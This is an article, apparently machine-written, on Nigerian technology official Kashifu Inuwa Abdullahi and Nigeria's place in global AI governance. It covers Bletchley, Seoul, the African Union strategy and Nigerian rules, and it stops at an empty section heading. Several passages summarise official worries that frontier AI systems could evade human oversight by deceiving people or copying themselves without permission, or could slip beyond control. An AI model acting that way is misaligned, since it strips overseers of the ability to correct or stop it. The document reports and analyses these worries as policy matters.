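# Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi on Nigeria's place in international AI governance

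## Abdullahi's office and Nigeria's signing of the Bletchley Declaration, 2019 to 2023

Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, a Nigerian technologist, has headed the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) since August 2019. NITDA is the federal agency that carries out the technology policy of Nigeria's communications ministry. Since 2022 Abdullahi has spoken often, in Nigeria and abroad, about who should write the rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and he argues that African countries must help write them.

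International AI governance consists of the declarations, treaties, technical standards and United Nations forums through which governments try to agree on how companies and states may build and use AI. Nigeria takes part as a member of the Global South, a name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific as a political group. In November 2023 it was one of 28 countries that, together with the European Union, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of the most capable AI systems. The communications minister, Bosun Tijani, represented Nigeria there rather than Abdullahi because of how Nigerian law arranges their two offices.

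### The agency and the ministry

Under its founding law, the National Assembly of Nigeria's *National Information Technology Development Agency Act* (2007), NITDA draws up national frameworks and guidelines for information technology, including technical standards, government computer systems and rural access. It also advises the government on legislation and supervises the organisations that run Nigeria's .ng internet domain. Failing to comply with its guidelines is an offence, and a first conviction can bring a fine of 200,000 naira, a year in prison or both. Part of the agency's funding comes from a 1 percent levy on the pre-tax profits of larger telecoms, internet, pension, banking and insurance companies.

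The President appoints the Director-General, who executes policy and runs NITDA from day to day, while a governing board has overall control. The minister may issue general policy directives, which the Director-General must follow. The President may remove a Director-General on the minister's recommendation. None of the agency's listed functions covers agreements with foreign governments. The Act, as passed in 2007, put NITDA under the minister for science and technology, but the communications ministry has since taken over that role. The State House's *President Tinubu Appoints New Leadership Across the Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy* (2023) lists NITDA among that ministry's agencies.

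Abdullahi was born in 1980 and took a computer science degree at Abubakar Tafawa Balewa University in Bauchi. He then worked for Galaxy Backbone, a state-owned network company, and for the Central Bank of Nigeria. The bank had seconded him to NITDA as technical assistant to its head, Isa Pantami, according to Daily Trust's *Abdullahi takes over from Pantami at NITDA*. He succeeded Pantami in 2019, when the President nominated Pantami as a minister. A presidential spokesman announced the appointment on 20 August, as Technext reported in *Meet Kashifu Abdullahi, NITDA's Newly Appointed Director General* (2019). Pantami went to the communications ministry, which by then supervised NITDA, as Techpoint Africa noted in *Former NITDA DG, Isa Pantami is Nigeria's new Minister of Communications*. Abdullahi therefore still reported to Pantami during his first term.

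President Muhammadu Buhari granted Abdullahi a second term in January 2023. Buhari's successor, Bola Tinubu, confirmed it that October for 2023 to 2027, according to *Tinubu Stamps Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi's Reappointment as DG NITDA* (Oluka, 2023). The Act allows at most two four-year terms.

The official biography that JICA, Japan's development agency, published as *Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, CCIE*, credits him with a programme to bring digital literacy to 95 percent of Nigerians by 2030, a part in the Nigeria Startup Act, and the groundwork for a separate data protection commission. This domestic work consisted of implementation and drafting. In *Know the Expert "Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi"*, an April 2025 interview with United Nations University, he described a typical division of labour. Tijani announced that Nigeria would host an international conference on digital government, and NITDA then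 set up the committees to organise it. Abdullahi credited the country's progress to the President's leadership and the minister's "guidance".

A minister, as a member of the federal cabinet, can commit the government to an international statement, while Abdullahi's speeches are not binding on anyone. They are still worth following closely because he leads the agency that would have to turn much of any such commitment into guidelines, and because he set out a view on AI rules more than a year before Tijani went to Bletchley.

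### The argument in Riyadh, September 2022

Abdullahi spoke in person at the second Global AI Summit in Riyadh, a three-day conference that opened on 13 September 2022. His plenary session covered AI communities in the European Union, Latin America, Asia and Africa. *Global summit on artificial intelligence begins in Riyadh* (Ahmed, 2022) reports more than 10,000 participants and 200 speakers from 90 countries. The summit was not an intergovernmental negotiation. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and few governments were treating AI as urgent.

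Most of what is known about the speech seems to come from a single NITDA statement. Odoh's *NITDA Canvasses For Safer Artificial Intelligence* (2022) attributed the account to the agency, and other outlets printed nearly the same sentences. The fullest version is Tech and Biz's *DG NITDA canvasses for safer artificial intelligence utilization* (2022).

Abdullahi bases his argument on the fact that people have to accept a system's terms before they can use it. They do this so often, he said, that they now obey the rules of technologies more than the rules of their own country. Voters can replace a parliament, and a parliament can amend the country's laws, but neither has much influence over a company's terms of use, particularly when the company is abroad.

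Abdullahi also said that if only a few "techy people" build AI, they will build it with a "techy mindset", although others will use it in criminal justice, recruitment and profiling. He called software engineers "social engineers" too, meaning that their design choices can set social policy. A programmer who decides how a hiring tool ranks applicants, for example, makes a small social policy decision, perhaps without noticing. Abdullahi concluded that governments need ethics, codes and standards for anyone who designs a system that makes decisions on the state's behalf, or decisions that a community must follow.

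He did not want officials to write those rules alone. People should stop looking at technology only as consumers, who ask what it costs, or as capitalists, who ask how to profit from it. They should look at it as citizens and ask how it changes the way they live together. Governments should therefore "co-create" the rules with the people who build and use the systems, because the technology is new and still changing. He warned specifically against laws made from "armchair theory". (Odoh's report dropped a "not" from this sentence, so that Abdullahi appears to recommend armchair theory. The Guardian Nigeria's *NITDA canvasses safer use of artificial intelligence* has the sentence the right way round, as do the others.)

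"You cannot regulate what you don't know," Abdullahi said. He compared regulation to installing a traffic light, which an authority should do only after it understands the traffic patterns. By the same reasoning, a government that regulates AI before it knows how people use it may burden harmless uses and miss harmful ones.

The comparison is a good argument against haste, but it is in tension with Abdullahi's warning in the same speech that AI was still at a "narrow" stage and that once it became superintelligent "we cannot control it anymore". He also said that people talk about the promise of these technologies and mostly keep silent about their "deadly risk". If control could be lost for good, watching the traffic first is also risky. His answer, so far as the speech contains one, was that nobody could write the right regulation that day and that the rules would have to evolve. That may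 work where a regulator can correct its mistakes, but it is a weaker answer to a permanent loss of control.

A foreign company that runs an AI system on its own servers also knows how people use it, while a Nigerian regulator mostly does not. Abdullahi seems to have had something like this in mind when he discussed corporate power. He said that large technology companies hold so much data that they are more powerful than some sovereign states. He borrowed two terms from the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff: "surveillance capitalism", in which companies collect data on people's behaviour for profit, and "instrumentarian power", the ability to steer people with that data without their knowledge. He wanted the companies to be more open and accountable. He also complained that they buy up anyone working in their niche, and he asked for a level playing field so that local start-ups could grow.

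Abdullahi did not think companies could be left to regulate themselves, because they mostly build their self-regulation "in another jurisdiction". He also opposed total state control, which he said could produce dictators. As an example of Nigeria's efforts, he cited its Code of Practice for online platforms, which aimed to make whatever is illegal offline illegal online too.

In the remarks quoted by IT Edge News, Abdullahi addressed the global technology community and complained about rules made elsewhere, but the remedies he described were for governments to work out at home with their own developers and users. He proposed no treaty or international body, and he did not ask for African seats in one. The quotations therefore do not fully support the outlet's presentation of his remarks as a call for common global rules, under the headline *NITDA boss in Riyadh urges for unified global frameworks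 to regulate AI*. His later argument for an African say follows naturally from his complaint about foreign rules, but he had not yet made it publicly in September 2022.

### What the governments agreed at Bletchley

The British government convened the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The governments produced the Bletchley Declaration.

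Canada's Department of Justice defines a declaration as a written statement of principles that is generally not binding, though it may have political or moral force. A treaty, which may also be called a convention, is legally binding. Press reports blurred this difference. Quenum (2023), in *Nigeria, Kenya, and Rwanda sign global declaration on AI risks and opportunities*, called the text a "global convention", and most Nigerian outlets wrote that the countries had signed it. The official version, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ends with a list of the countries "represented". "Signing" is convenient shorthand as long as readers don't take it to mean a legal obligation.

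The governments focused mainly on frontier AI, which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. They also included narrower systems with comparably dangerous capabilities. The definition changes as the technology advances, so a model at the frontier in November 2023 is far behind it three years later.

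The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration were concerned that people may deliberately misuse frontier AI models, or that developers may fail to keep the models' behaviour in line with human intentions, which the declaration calls "issues of control". They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They said the dangers arose partly because the models' capabilities were not fully understood and were therefore hard to predict. Because AI was changing at a fast and uncertain rate while investment accelerated, they called it especially urgent to understand the risks and how to address them.

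Before the passage on frontier risks, the declaration covers risks from AI already in use in housing, employment, education, health and justice. The governments wrote that human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy all need attention, and called these issues "critically important".

The declaration's four firmest commitments use the verb "resolve". The governments resolved to work together on safe and human-centric AI through existing forums; to cooperate more closely to identify frontier risks, understand them and "as appropriate act"; to support an international network of research on frontier safety; and to keep up an inclusive global dialogue. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies in each country, though approaches "may differ based on national circumstances".

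The declaration mentions developing countries by name once, where the governments "welcome" policies that could help such countries build their AI capacity and use AI for sustainable growth. "Welcome" is one of the weakest verbs diplomats use, because it only expresses approval of something somebody else might do.

The Bletchley Declaration does not require any country to pass a law, spend money, test a model or report on its progress. It sets no deadlines, though the signatories hoped to meet again in 2024, and it creates no body to check what each country has done. AI companies are not parties to it, but the governments wrote that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans. In a separate statement at the summit, some countries and companies agreed that governments would test new models before release.

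The countries at the summit welcomed a report on the state of the science, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead with advice from an expert panel that included their representatives. Through the panel, these governments could comment on the evidence, an opportunity that countries not at the summit did not automatically have. For a country like Nigeria, this may have been the summit's most practical result, although the declaration does not mention it.

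### Tijani at the summit, and the British offer

Tijani, who had taken office only that August, was Nigeria's representative, according to Nairametrics in *Nigeria, 27 other countries sign 'Bletchley Declaration' on AI safety*. Kenya and Rwanda were the only other African signatories, as Condia pointed out in *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'*, so three of the African Union's 55 members signed. Of the three, only Rwanda had a national AI strategy at the time, according to Quenum. Nigeria's came later and referred to Bletchley.

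Tijani talked mostly about opportunity. Quenum reported him as saying that AI offered his generation a historic chance to spread access to "insights and intelligence for global development", but that people had to stay conscious of the need for "safe ethical, and inclusive development". Toyosi Akerele-Ogunsiji, a Nigerian social entrepreneur who attended, wrote in *Of Guardrails, Sandboxes & Human Centred Artificial Intelligence* that Tijani had spoken about infrastructure and policy in African countries and had thanked Britain for including Nigeria in its AI for Development programme.

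Tijani also said that policymakers had a duty to make sure Nigeria "can participate and mainstream value creation from AI". The remark appears in a UK government press release about development funding, *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023). It fits much better there than in Daily Trust's report of the agreement, *Bletchley Declaration*, where it reads like a comment on AI safety. It is evidence of what Nigeria hoped to gain from British money and expertise, but it reveals little about what Tijani thought of catastrophic risk.

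The month before, his ministry had also published a draft blueprint that aimed to create about 50,000 jobs through AI by 2030 and raise Nigeria from 96th to the top 50 in AI readiness rankings, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria, UK, China in global effort to avoid catastrophic AI harm*.

Abdullahi is not known to have commented on the declaration at the time or soon after. Tinubu had confirmed him in office three weeks before the summit. At a security communications conference in Abuja in 2023, he spoke about using AI to raise productivity in key sectors of the economy, according to IT Edge News' *NITDA boss wants AI for enhanced economic productivity*. The summit was the minister's responsibility, so Abdullahi's silence is not strong evidence of his views, and nobody can cite him as a supporter or a critic of the text.

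Britain had been preparing for some weeks. In September 2023 it launched AI for Development with the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public research funder (AI News, 2023). In October Kumar Iyer, a senior official at the British foreign ministry, told an innovation conference in Lagos that Britain wanted to work with Nigeria on better data about education, health care and local crop diseases, and on the security risks of frontier models. He also advised governments not to rush into regulation (Akintaro, 2023), a position similar to Abdullahi's traffic light approach.

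On the first day of the summit, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners announced a larger offer, an £80 million collaboration on AI for development that would begin in sub-Saharan Africa. Britain's share was £38 million. The British programme aimed to set up or enlarge at least eight AI research laboratories at African universities, help at least ten countries write sound regulation, and bring the benefits of AI to 700 million speakers of 46 African languages. Nigeria was to receive investment in postgraduate research skills and local datasets, although the press release gave no figure for its share. Another goal was to make at least five African countries "globally influential" in the conversation about AI, so some of the support for an African voice in AI rules was to come from the aid budget of the summit's host.

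### Whose risks came first

Some researchers from the Global South have objected to how wealthy countries frame AI safety. Chinasa T. Okolo, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, opened the webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (Brookings, 2025) by arguing that discussions of AI safety often put Western perspectives and technical risk first and neglect broader harms to society. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies wanted safety defined broadly enough to include control over local data, economic resilience and local capacity to build AI. Grace Chege, of the ILINA Program, described how African researchers depend on companies in the Global North, which alone decide which parts of their models to share. Shortages of computing power, electricity and funding make this dependence worse.

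None of them was discussing the Bletchley text in particular, but its wording largely supports the charge on technical risk. The declaration's agenda is "for addressing frontier AI risk", and the research network is for frontier safety. The governments also named bias, privacy and human rights, but gave these nearer harms only a paragraph of concern and a general promise to cooperate. The chair's summary records a view among participants that present harms deserved the same urgency as future ones.

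"Western" fits less well, because China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia all agreed to the text. Frontier risks also affect poorer countries. At the same webinar, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that operators of scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia could use better AI to defraud more people, and that the defensive tools may cost more than countries in the region can afford. Chege defined AI safety as preventing harm to society from frontier systems, and her complaint was about who has the means to work on it.

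The declaration does least to address that complaint. It uses the word "inclusive" six times in a fairly short text, yet the governments set aside no seats, money or computing power for inclusion. The British funding did supply some of this, outside the declaration and on the donors' terms. But Brookings' *AI is not Africa's savior* found that it is hard to find out how governments carried out Bletchley and several later AI declarations, or what came of the money announced alongside them.

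In his Riyadh speech, Abdullahi had raised the worries that people might lose control of very advanced AI and that foreign companies already held too much power over Nigerians. The governments at Bletchley wrote at length about loss of control, but nothing about market power, acquisitions or dependence on foreign systems. Abdullahi had also said that self-regulation was not enough, while the governments asked AI companies for "context-appropriate transparency".

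## The African Union's AI strategy and Nigeria's own rules, 2024 to 2026

In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, African communications ministers met in Addis Ababa and approved the outline of a continental AI strategy. The African Union (AU) wanted the strategy to represent all its members, only three of which had signed at Bletchley.

The work had begun in 2019, when the same committee of ministers asked for a working group to study a common African stance on AI, according to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). In February 2024 the AU's Executive Council, usually made up of member states' foreign ministers, endorsed the outline. It told the AU Commission, the Union's secretariat, to write the full strategy quickly. The Commission held online consultations that April, with technical support from UNESCO.

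More than 130 ministers and experts met online from 11 to 13 June 2024, and the ministers unanimously endorsed the continental AI strategy, as the AU announced in *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). The committee's chair, Nthati Moorosi of Lesotho, raised the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend. She expected "the global community" to work on it and wanted Africa's needs considered in that work. The Executive Council adopted the strategy in Accra on 18 and 19 July.

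Abdullahi does not appear in the strategy's list of contributors. The AU's press release on the June session quotes no Nigerian, and the Nairametrics report on the adoption does not mention him.

### What the strategy contains

The African Union's strategy sets out five focus areas: using AI for development, reducing its risks, building capabilities such as electricity, data and skills, cooperating inside and outside Africa, and attracting investment. (A later chapter adds governance as a sixth.) It lists fifteen areas for action under these, with agriculture, health and education as the first sectors for AI.

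The strategy's first phase, in 2025 and 2026, covers governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and an AI advisory board. The AU is to review progress in 2027 and start the core projects in 2028, and it aims to meet the strategy's objectives by 2030.

The African Union's AI strategy says member states should write national AI strategies after open public consultation, declare AI a national priority, train specialists and keep them in Africa, and raise money at home. They should also develop flexible rules for the safety of advanced AI systems. The strategy calls full enforcement of existing laws on data protection, competition, consumer rights and cybersecurity "a crucial first step", and governments would look for gaps only after that. This order fits well with Abdullahi's traffic light comparison in Riyadh. But the strategy also calls for independent institutions that can enforce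 standards and give redress, and for public registers of the AI systems in use and the incidents they cause.

The chapter on safety starts by narrowly defining a system as safe and secure if unauthorised people cannot get into it, no data leaks, and its operators quickly find and contain any breach. It then takes a wider list of threats from a British government paper on generative AI: cyberattacks and fraud, fake media in politics, and physical danger from AI in infrastructure and weapons. The chapter also adds a military risk of its own. If one state's AI system wrongly predicts a conflict, that state may prepare for war, its rival may respond in kind, and each side's preparations then seem to confirm the other's prediction.

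The African Union's AI strategy gives little attention to loss of control over a very capable system, a main worry at Bletchley. It mentions existential risk as a subject of global debate in which the AU Commission should lead Africa's participation. Yet its proposal for an independent regional ethics board goes further than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. The board would review applications from research groups that plan new, large-scale AI systems with significant effects on African societies. The strategy does not explain how the board could make a company in California apply.

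The African Union's AI strategy is more concerned with dependence. It warns that AI from outside Africa may undermine national sovereignty, and that most data on Africans is now available to "a handful of companies". Abdullahi had made much the same complaint about data and corporate power two years earlier.

The African Union's AI strategy says Africa has had only a limited presence in discussions of global AI rules. It gives several reasons: developed countries host most of the forums, travel is expensive, and African officials often don't hear about the meetings or lack the training to follow some of the technical debate. Many African experts do attend, which the strategy describes as brain drain. It recommends training diplomats, agreeing on common positions before major events, using the AU's membership of the G20 group of large economies, and bidding to host the events. This is more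 modest than demanding seats, but probably more useful, since an unprepared delegation can do little with a seat.

### Force and funding

The strategy is a policy framework and does not bind member states as a treaty would. It gives them the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it out through their own national strategies, and it sets no penalty for a state that does nothing. The AU can only monitor and compare states, using a readiness index, a public dashboard and the 2027 review. The Commission might have preferred a strategy because a treaty can take years to enter into force. Member states adopted the Malabo Convention, the AU's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, in 2014, but it did not enter into force until June 2023.

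The Executive Council has also been wary of new commitments for the AU itself. In its *Decision on the Reports of the Specialized Technical Committees* (2024), from the February session, it recalled a moratorium on new AU structures and stressed that the decisions which followed should have no financial, legal or structural implications for the Union. The decision predates Accra by five months, so it does not settle the status of the final strategy, but it suggests that the advisory board, ethics board and expert group the drafters wanted would be hard to set up.

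The strategy contains no budget. It calls for African governments and companies to provide most of the investment, so that the continent keeps control of its AI, but it also includes plans to seek money from foreign governments, development funds and philanthropists. The AU's finances make the aim of mostly African funding look optimistic. At the same Accra session, the Executive Council approved a 2025 budget of $608 million and capped member states' contributions at $200 million, according to the African Union's *Decisions* (2024). International partners were to pay 58.1 percent of the total and 77.5 percent of the programme budget.

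### Kigali, Addis Ababa and ECOWAS

The next large promise, about money, came on 4 April 2025, when ministers and officials signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the signatories as the AU, the Smart Africa alliance and 52 countries, including Nigeria, but does not name the person who signed for each country.

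The declaration's commitments include an Africa AI Council for high-level cooperation, shared computing infrastructure under African control, and a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, according to a newsletter by CIL (2025), a centre for international law in Singapore. *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund* (Khoza, 2025) reported that the money would come from public, private and philanthropic sources. The sum is almost a hundred times the AU's whole 2025 budget.

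A year later the AU still had no such fund of its own. On 16 April 2026 its Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts, asked the Commission to speed up work on "an African Fund for AI". The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) does not make clear whether this is the Kigali fund or another one. The ministers also asked member states to carry out the continental strategy faster, and called for coordinated positions to strengthen Africa's part in setting global norms. They told the Commission to speed up work on a common African position on AI, peace and security, which was still unfinished.

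The communiqué is bolder than the strategy in one respect. The ministers advocated industrial policies that support storing data within Africa, transferring technology and disclosing source code. The big AI companies would strongly resist disclosing source code, and the ministers did not say how African states could insist on it.

In January 2026, ECOWAS, the West African bloc to which Nigeria belongs, adopted a resolution to develop a regional framework for AI governance. The framework is meant to cover algorithmic bias, job losses and false information, according to *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026), a study by the monitoring group Digital Policy Alert with AI Safety Nigeria. The resolution itself gave Nigeria no new rules to apply.

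A trade agreement may commit Nigeria to more. In November 2025 the country ratified the Digital Trade Protocol of the African free trade area. The protocol is a treaty, and it requires its parties, though only in general terms, to develop governance frameworks for the ethical, trusted, safe and responsible use of emerging technologies.

### How far Nigeria has done what the strategy asks

Nigeria met the first request in September 2025, when Tijani's ministry published a National AI Strategy for 2025 to 2029. The strategy has 34 measures and three objectives: economic growth, social inclusion and technological leadership. One target is to give 70 percent of young workers basic AI skills. The strategy refers to the Bletchley Declaration, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and a US risk management framework, but it is not binding.

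In February 2025, Abdullahi's agency, NITDA, issued guidelines that require federal institutions to get its approval before buying AI-enabled systems worth 10 million naira or more. This requirement is close to the procurement standards the AU wanted. NITDA also houses the National Centre for AI and Robotics, which the government founded in 2020 for research, training and governance. NITDA's March 2025 AI roadmap covers the agency's own office work, with targets such as halving document processing time.

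Nigeria also has general laws that apply to AI, which the AU recommends as a starting point. The Data Protection Act of 2023 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone, and to ask for a human to intervene. A directive in force since September 2025 tells organisations that use AI with personal data to test their tools before deployment, monitor them afterwards, and stop using them if they cannot reduce the risks enough.

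Nigeria had no AI statute as of July 2026. The National Assembly was considering three main bills:

- The National AI Regulatory Authority Bill, in the House of Representatives since October 2024, combines four earlier proposals and would create a central body to enforce AI standards.
- The National AI Commission Bill, in the Senate since February 2025, would create a separate AI regulator.
- The Nigerian AI Bill, in the House since October 2025, would set rules for developing and using AI.

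The full texts are not public, so it is hard to say how much of its present role Abdullahi's agency, NITDA, would lose to a new regulator.

Buza and Taha compare Nigeria with eight other African countries. The table shows the position in July 2026.

| Country | National AI strategy or policy | AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Strategy for 2025–2029 | Several in the National Assembly |
| Algeria | Still a draft | None listed |
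| Egypt | Strategy for 2025–2030 and a governance framework | None listed |
| Ethiopia | Policy of 2024 | None listed |
| Ghana | Strategy for 2025–2035 | Draft, not yet in parliament |
| Kenya | Strategy for 2025–2030 | In the Senate since February 2026 |
| Morocco | Morocco AI 2030 roadmap | In parliament |
| Rwanda | Policy of 2023 | None listed |
| South Africa | Government withdrew its policy | None listed |

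None of the nine has a comprehensive AI law. Nigeria is therefore typical in relying on a strategy. It is also among the more active countries in proposing legislation, though a bill shows only what some legislators want.

### The 2026 index

Nigeria does much better in the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the South Africa-based Global Center on AI Governance published in July 2026. Nigeria ranked 38th of 135 countries and first in Africa, with 45.93 points out of 100, according to a Premium Times report on allAfrica (2026). Norway led with 74.20. The African average was 21.79, and South Africa ranked second on the continent with 29.68.

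The index measures how well countries are building the frameworks, institutions and safeguards for responsible AI. Its five dimensions are all linked to human rights, so Nigeria's rank does not measure how prepared it is for the frontier risks in the Bletchley Declaration. Nigeria scored highest on trust and safety (63.45), lowest on AI use in public service (23.65), and also poorly on civil society engagement (26.94). The researchers praised the country for combining AI training with protection of children's data.

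South Africa's second place is odd, since its government had withdrawn its draft AI policy in April. Either the index gives heavy weight to other laws and institutions, or the researchers collected their evidence before the withdrawal. In both cases, a country can rank high without an AI policy in place.

Tijani, the minister, said that Nigeria had climbed 42 places and that the result affirmed a belief that Africa must "help shape how these technologies are governed". Nigerian newspapers more often report Abdullahi making this case for an African say.

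### Can the institutions keep up?

Critics of AI policy in Africa object less to what governments have written than to the lack of anyone to carry it out. African Arguments' *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (2026) tests strategies by whether they specify who escalates the problem, how, and how soon if a government agency's AI system harms somebody. Few strategies specify this. Zimbabwe launched an ambitious strategy in 2026, but none of the bodies it proposed was yet operating, according to the news site iAfrica. South Africa's government withdrew its draft AI policy after the discovery of AI-generated references that officials had failed to check.

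Binding AI regulation is also rare in Africa. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* reports that, in one assessment, fully binding rules cover only 4.68 percent of the African indicators, while nearly 79.5 percent have no specific regulation.

The best reply is that richer governments have the same trouble. African Arguments itself notes that several European Union states struggled to set up the institutions the EU's AI Act requires. In July 2026 the EU postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems from that August to December 2027 at the earliest. Defenders of the AU can add that its timetable reserves 2025 and 2026 for frameworks, so it is too early to condemn the strategy for having few results.

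This is a fair answer to the charge of slowness, but it is less convincing about capacity. The EU delayed a binding law that already had regulators and funding, while most African governments still have neither. Nigeria is somewhere in between. If a federal agency uses an algorithm to refuse a Nigerian a benefit, that person can already demand that a human review the case. But someone harmed by a faulty AI tool in a clinic has no AI regulator to turn to and would have to seek a remedy under general consumer or health law.

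## The call for an African say in global AI rules, 2024

Abdullahi made his most direct case yet for giving Africa a say in global AI rules in a keynote for Nigeria Fintech Week, a trade conference, on 10 October 2024. BusinessDay reported that Emmanuel Edet, who directs NITDA's work on standards and guidelines, read the speech, "Global AI Regulation: The Role of Africa and the Global South", on his behalf. It is therefore good evidence of Abdullahi's official position, but weaker evidence of his own choice of words.

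In 2024, Abdullahi called for Africa to help write international AI rules. Two years earlier, in Riyadh, he had asked governments to involve their developers and users in writing domestic rules.

### The argument of the speech

Abdullahi began by saying that the rapid deployment of AI was happening "primarily in the Global North", according to Akintaro (2024) in *Why Africa must be fully involved in AI regulation*. The United States, China and the European Union had made progress on governing AI, but their rules often reflected their own conditions and priorities. Lagos, Nairobi and Johannesburg face different problems from Silicon Valley or Europe's Schengen area. He said foreign rule-makers might overlook gaps in infrastructure, education systems and social values.

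He also said that "AI's impact will be global, and its regulation must be global as well". He therefore concluded that the voices of the Global South, and of Africa in particular, must be central to the discussion, or AI would serve a "privileged few" in richer countries.

Abdullahi proposed two ways for African countries to gain a say in global AI rules. They should form alliances with one another and with the rest of the Global South, through organisations such as the African Union, whose AI strategy he called a step in the right direction. They should also invest at home in AI talent, research and local products, so that they have something to contribute to global standards. He cited two of Nigeria's own efforts, the National Centre for AI and Robotics and a workshop at which more than 120 experts had worked on a national AI strategy.

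If conditions in Lagos differ so much from those in California, that is a reason for Nigeria to write its own rules, but not obviously a reason for global ones. Abdullahi seems to answer that global rules are coming anyway and should leave room for local differences. But he named no forum in which Africa should have more seats and no rule that African negotiators should ask for, at least in the parts of the speech that the press reported.

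Some other speakers were more optimistic. Bola Adesina, a consultant, told a panel that AI offered Africa a level playing field for about the first time, because "we're all starting from the same point". That is hard to reconcile with Abdullahi's text, in which he acknowledged that many African countries lacked the digital infrastructure, regulation and money to make full use of AI.

### The risks he named

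In the speech, Abdullahi listed data privacy, algorithmic bias, lost jobs and geopolitical competition. His examples of bias were from job placement and credit approval, a sensible choice for an audience of lenders and payment companies.

Neither press report records him mentioning frontier risks, such as losing control of a very capable system or terrorists using one to make a biological weapon. He had warned about such a loss of control in Riyadh in 2022, and may have raised it again in a part of this speech that went unquoted.

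Abdullahi left out frontier risks, which would have given him a stronger case for global rules than most of the risks he listed. A national regulator can do a good deal about privacy and bias. If a Nigerian bank uses a biased credit model, for example, Nigerian law applies to the bank even when the model's developer is abroad. But no national regulator can deal alone with a model that helps someone make a pathogen, because such a model threatens every country, wherever its developer is based.

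Nigeria's government had already agreed to language on those risks. In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries, including Nigeria, and a representative of the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that frontier models could pose severe risks by helping people make chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, whether through deception or by copying themselves without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe. They also recognised that governments have a role in promoting outside evaluations of dangerous models developed in their own jurisdictions, which requires little of a country where no such models are developed.

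### Seven countries and 118

A month before the speech, the United Nations had published *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which contained the best-known figures on who takes part in AI governance. It was the final report of an expert advisory body that the UN Secretary-General had formed in October 2023 and whose members served in a personal capacity.

The experts took seven initiatives from outside the UN and counted how many of the UN's 193 member states were party to each:

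- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the ministerial text from Seoul (2024)

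Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven. Another 118 countries were party to none, and Africa had the largest number of them.

| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
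| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The figure of seven is less striking given which initiatives the experts chose. The seven countries are the G7, and one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7's own ministers, so no other country could have been party to all of them. If the experts had left that statement out, nine countries would have been party to every initiative.

The figure of 118 is much better evidence for Abdullahi's argument, though it too depends on what the experts chose to count. They left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, which are open to nearly every country. They also gave countries no credit for belonging to the African Union. They counted endorsements, which are weak evidence of who shaped a text.

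Nigeria is one of the six African exceptions. It is party to one of the seven through its agreement at Bletchley, and apparently to another through Seoul (the experts call the Seoul text a "declaration", but they seem to mean the statement that names Nigeria). Those are probably its only two, since it does not belong to the G7, the G20, the OECD or the Council of Europe. Only 54 countries were party to two or more, so the count supports Abdullahi's point about Africa much better than it would support a complaint about Nigeria's own exclusion.

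In covering the speech, Akintaro drew the connection to the UN report but incorrectly wrote that only seven countries "are currently involved in the governance of AI". Seven countries were party to all seven initiatives, but 75 were party to at least one. The UN's press release had stated the figure of seven correctly, in a passage quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General’s Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*.

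Like Abdullahi, the UN experts thought it unfair that some countries were absent from global AI rule-making. They also argued that rules with gaps in their coverage work badly, because countries may compete by lowering their standards. They noted that the major initiatives gave little space to some topics that matter more in certain regions, including access to computing power, the governance of training data, discrimination against marginalised groups and AI in armed conflict.

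They also published a survey of 348 AI experts from 68 countries, carried out in May 2024. Respondents rated, on a five-point scale, how worried they were that harms from AI would become substantially worse or more widespread within 18 months. African respondents averaged 4.26, against 3.93 for those from Western countries. Non-Western experts were also more worried than Western ones about AI systems taking unintended actions on their own (3.28 against 2.95), although both groups put this near the bottom of a list of 14 harms. The organisers recruited people through their own networks and by referral, so the averages don't represent all experts. Still, they are some evidence that experts outside the West also worry about losing control of AI.

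### New York, September 2024

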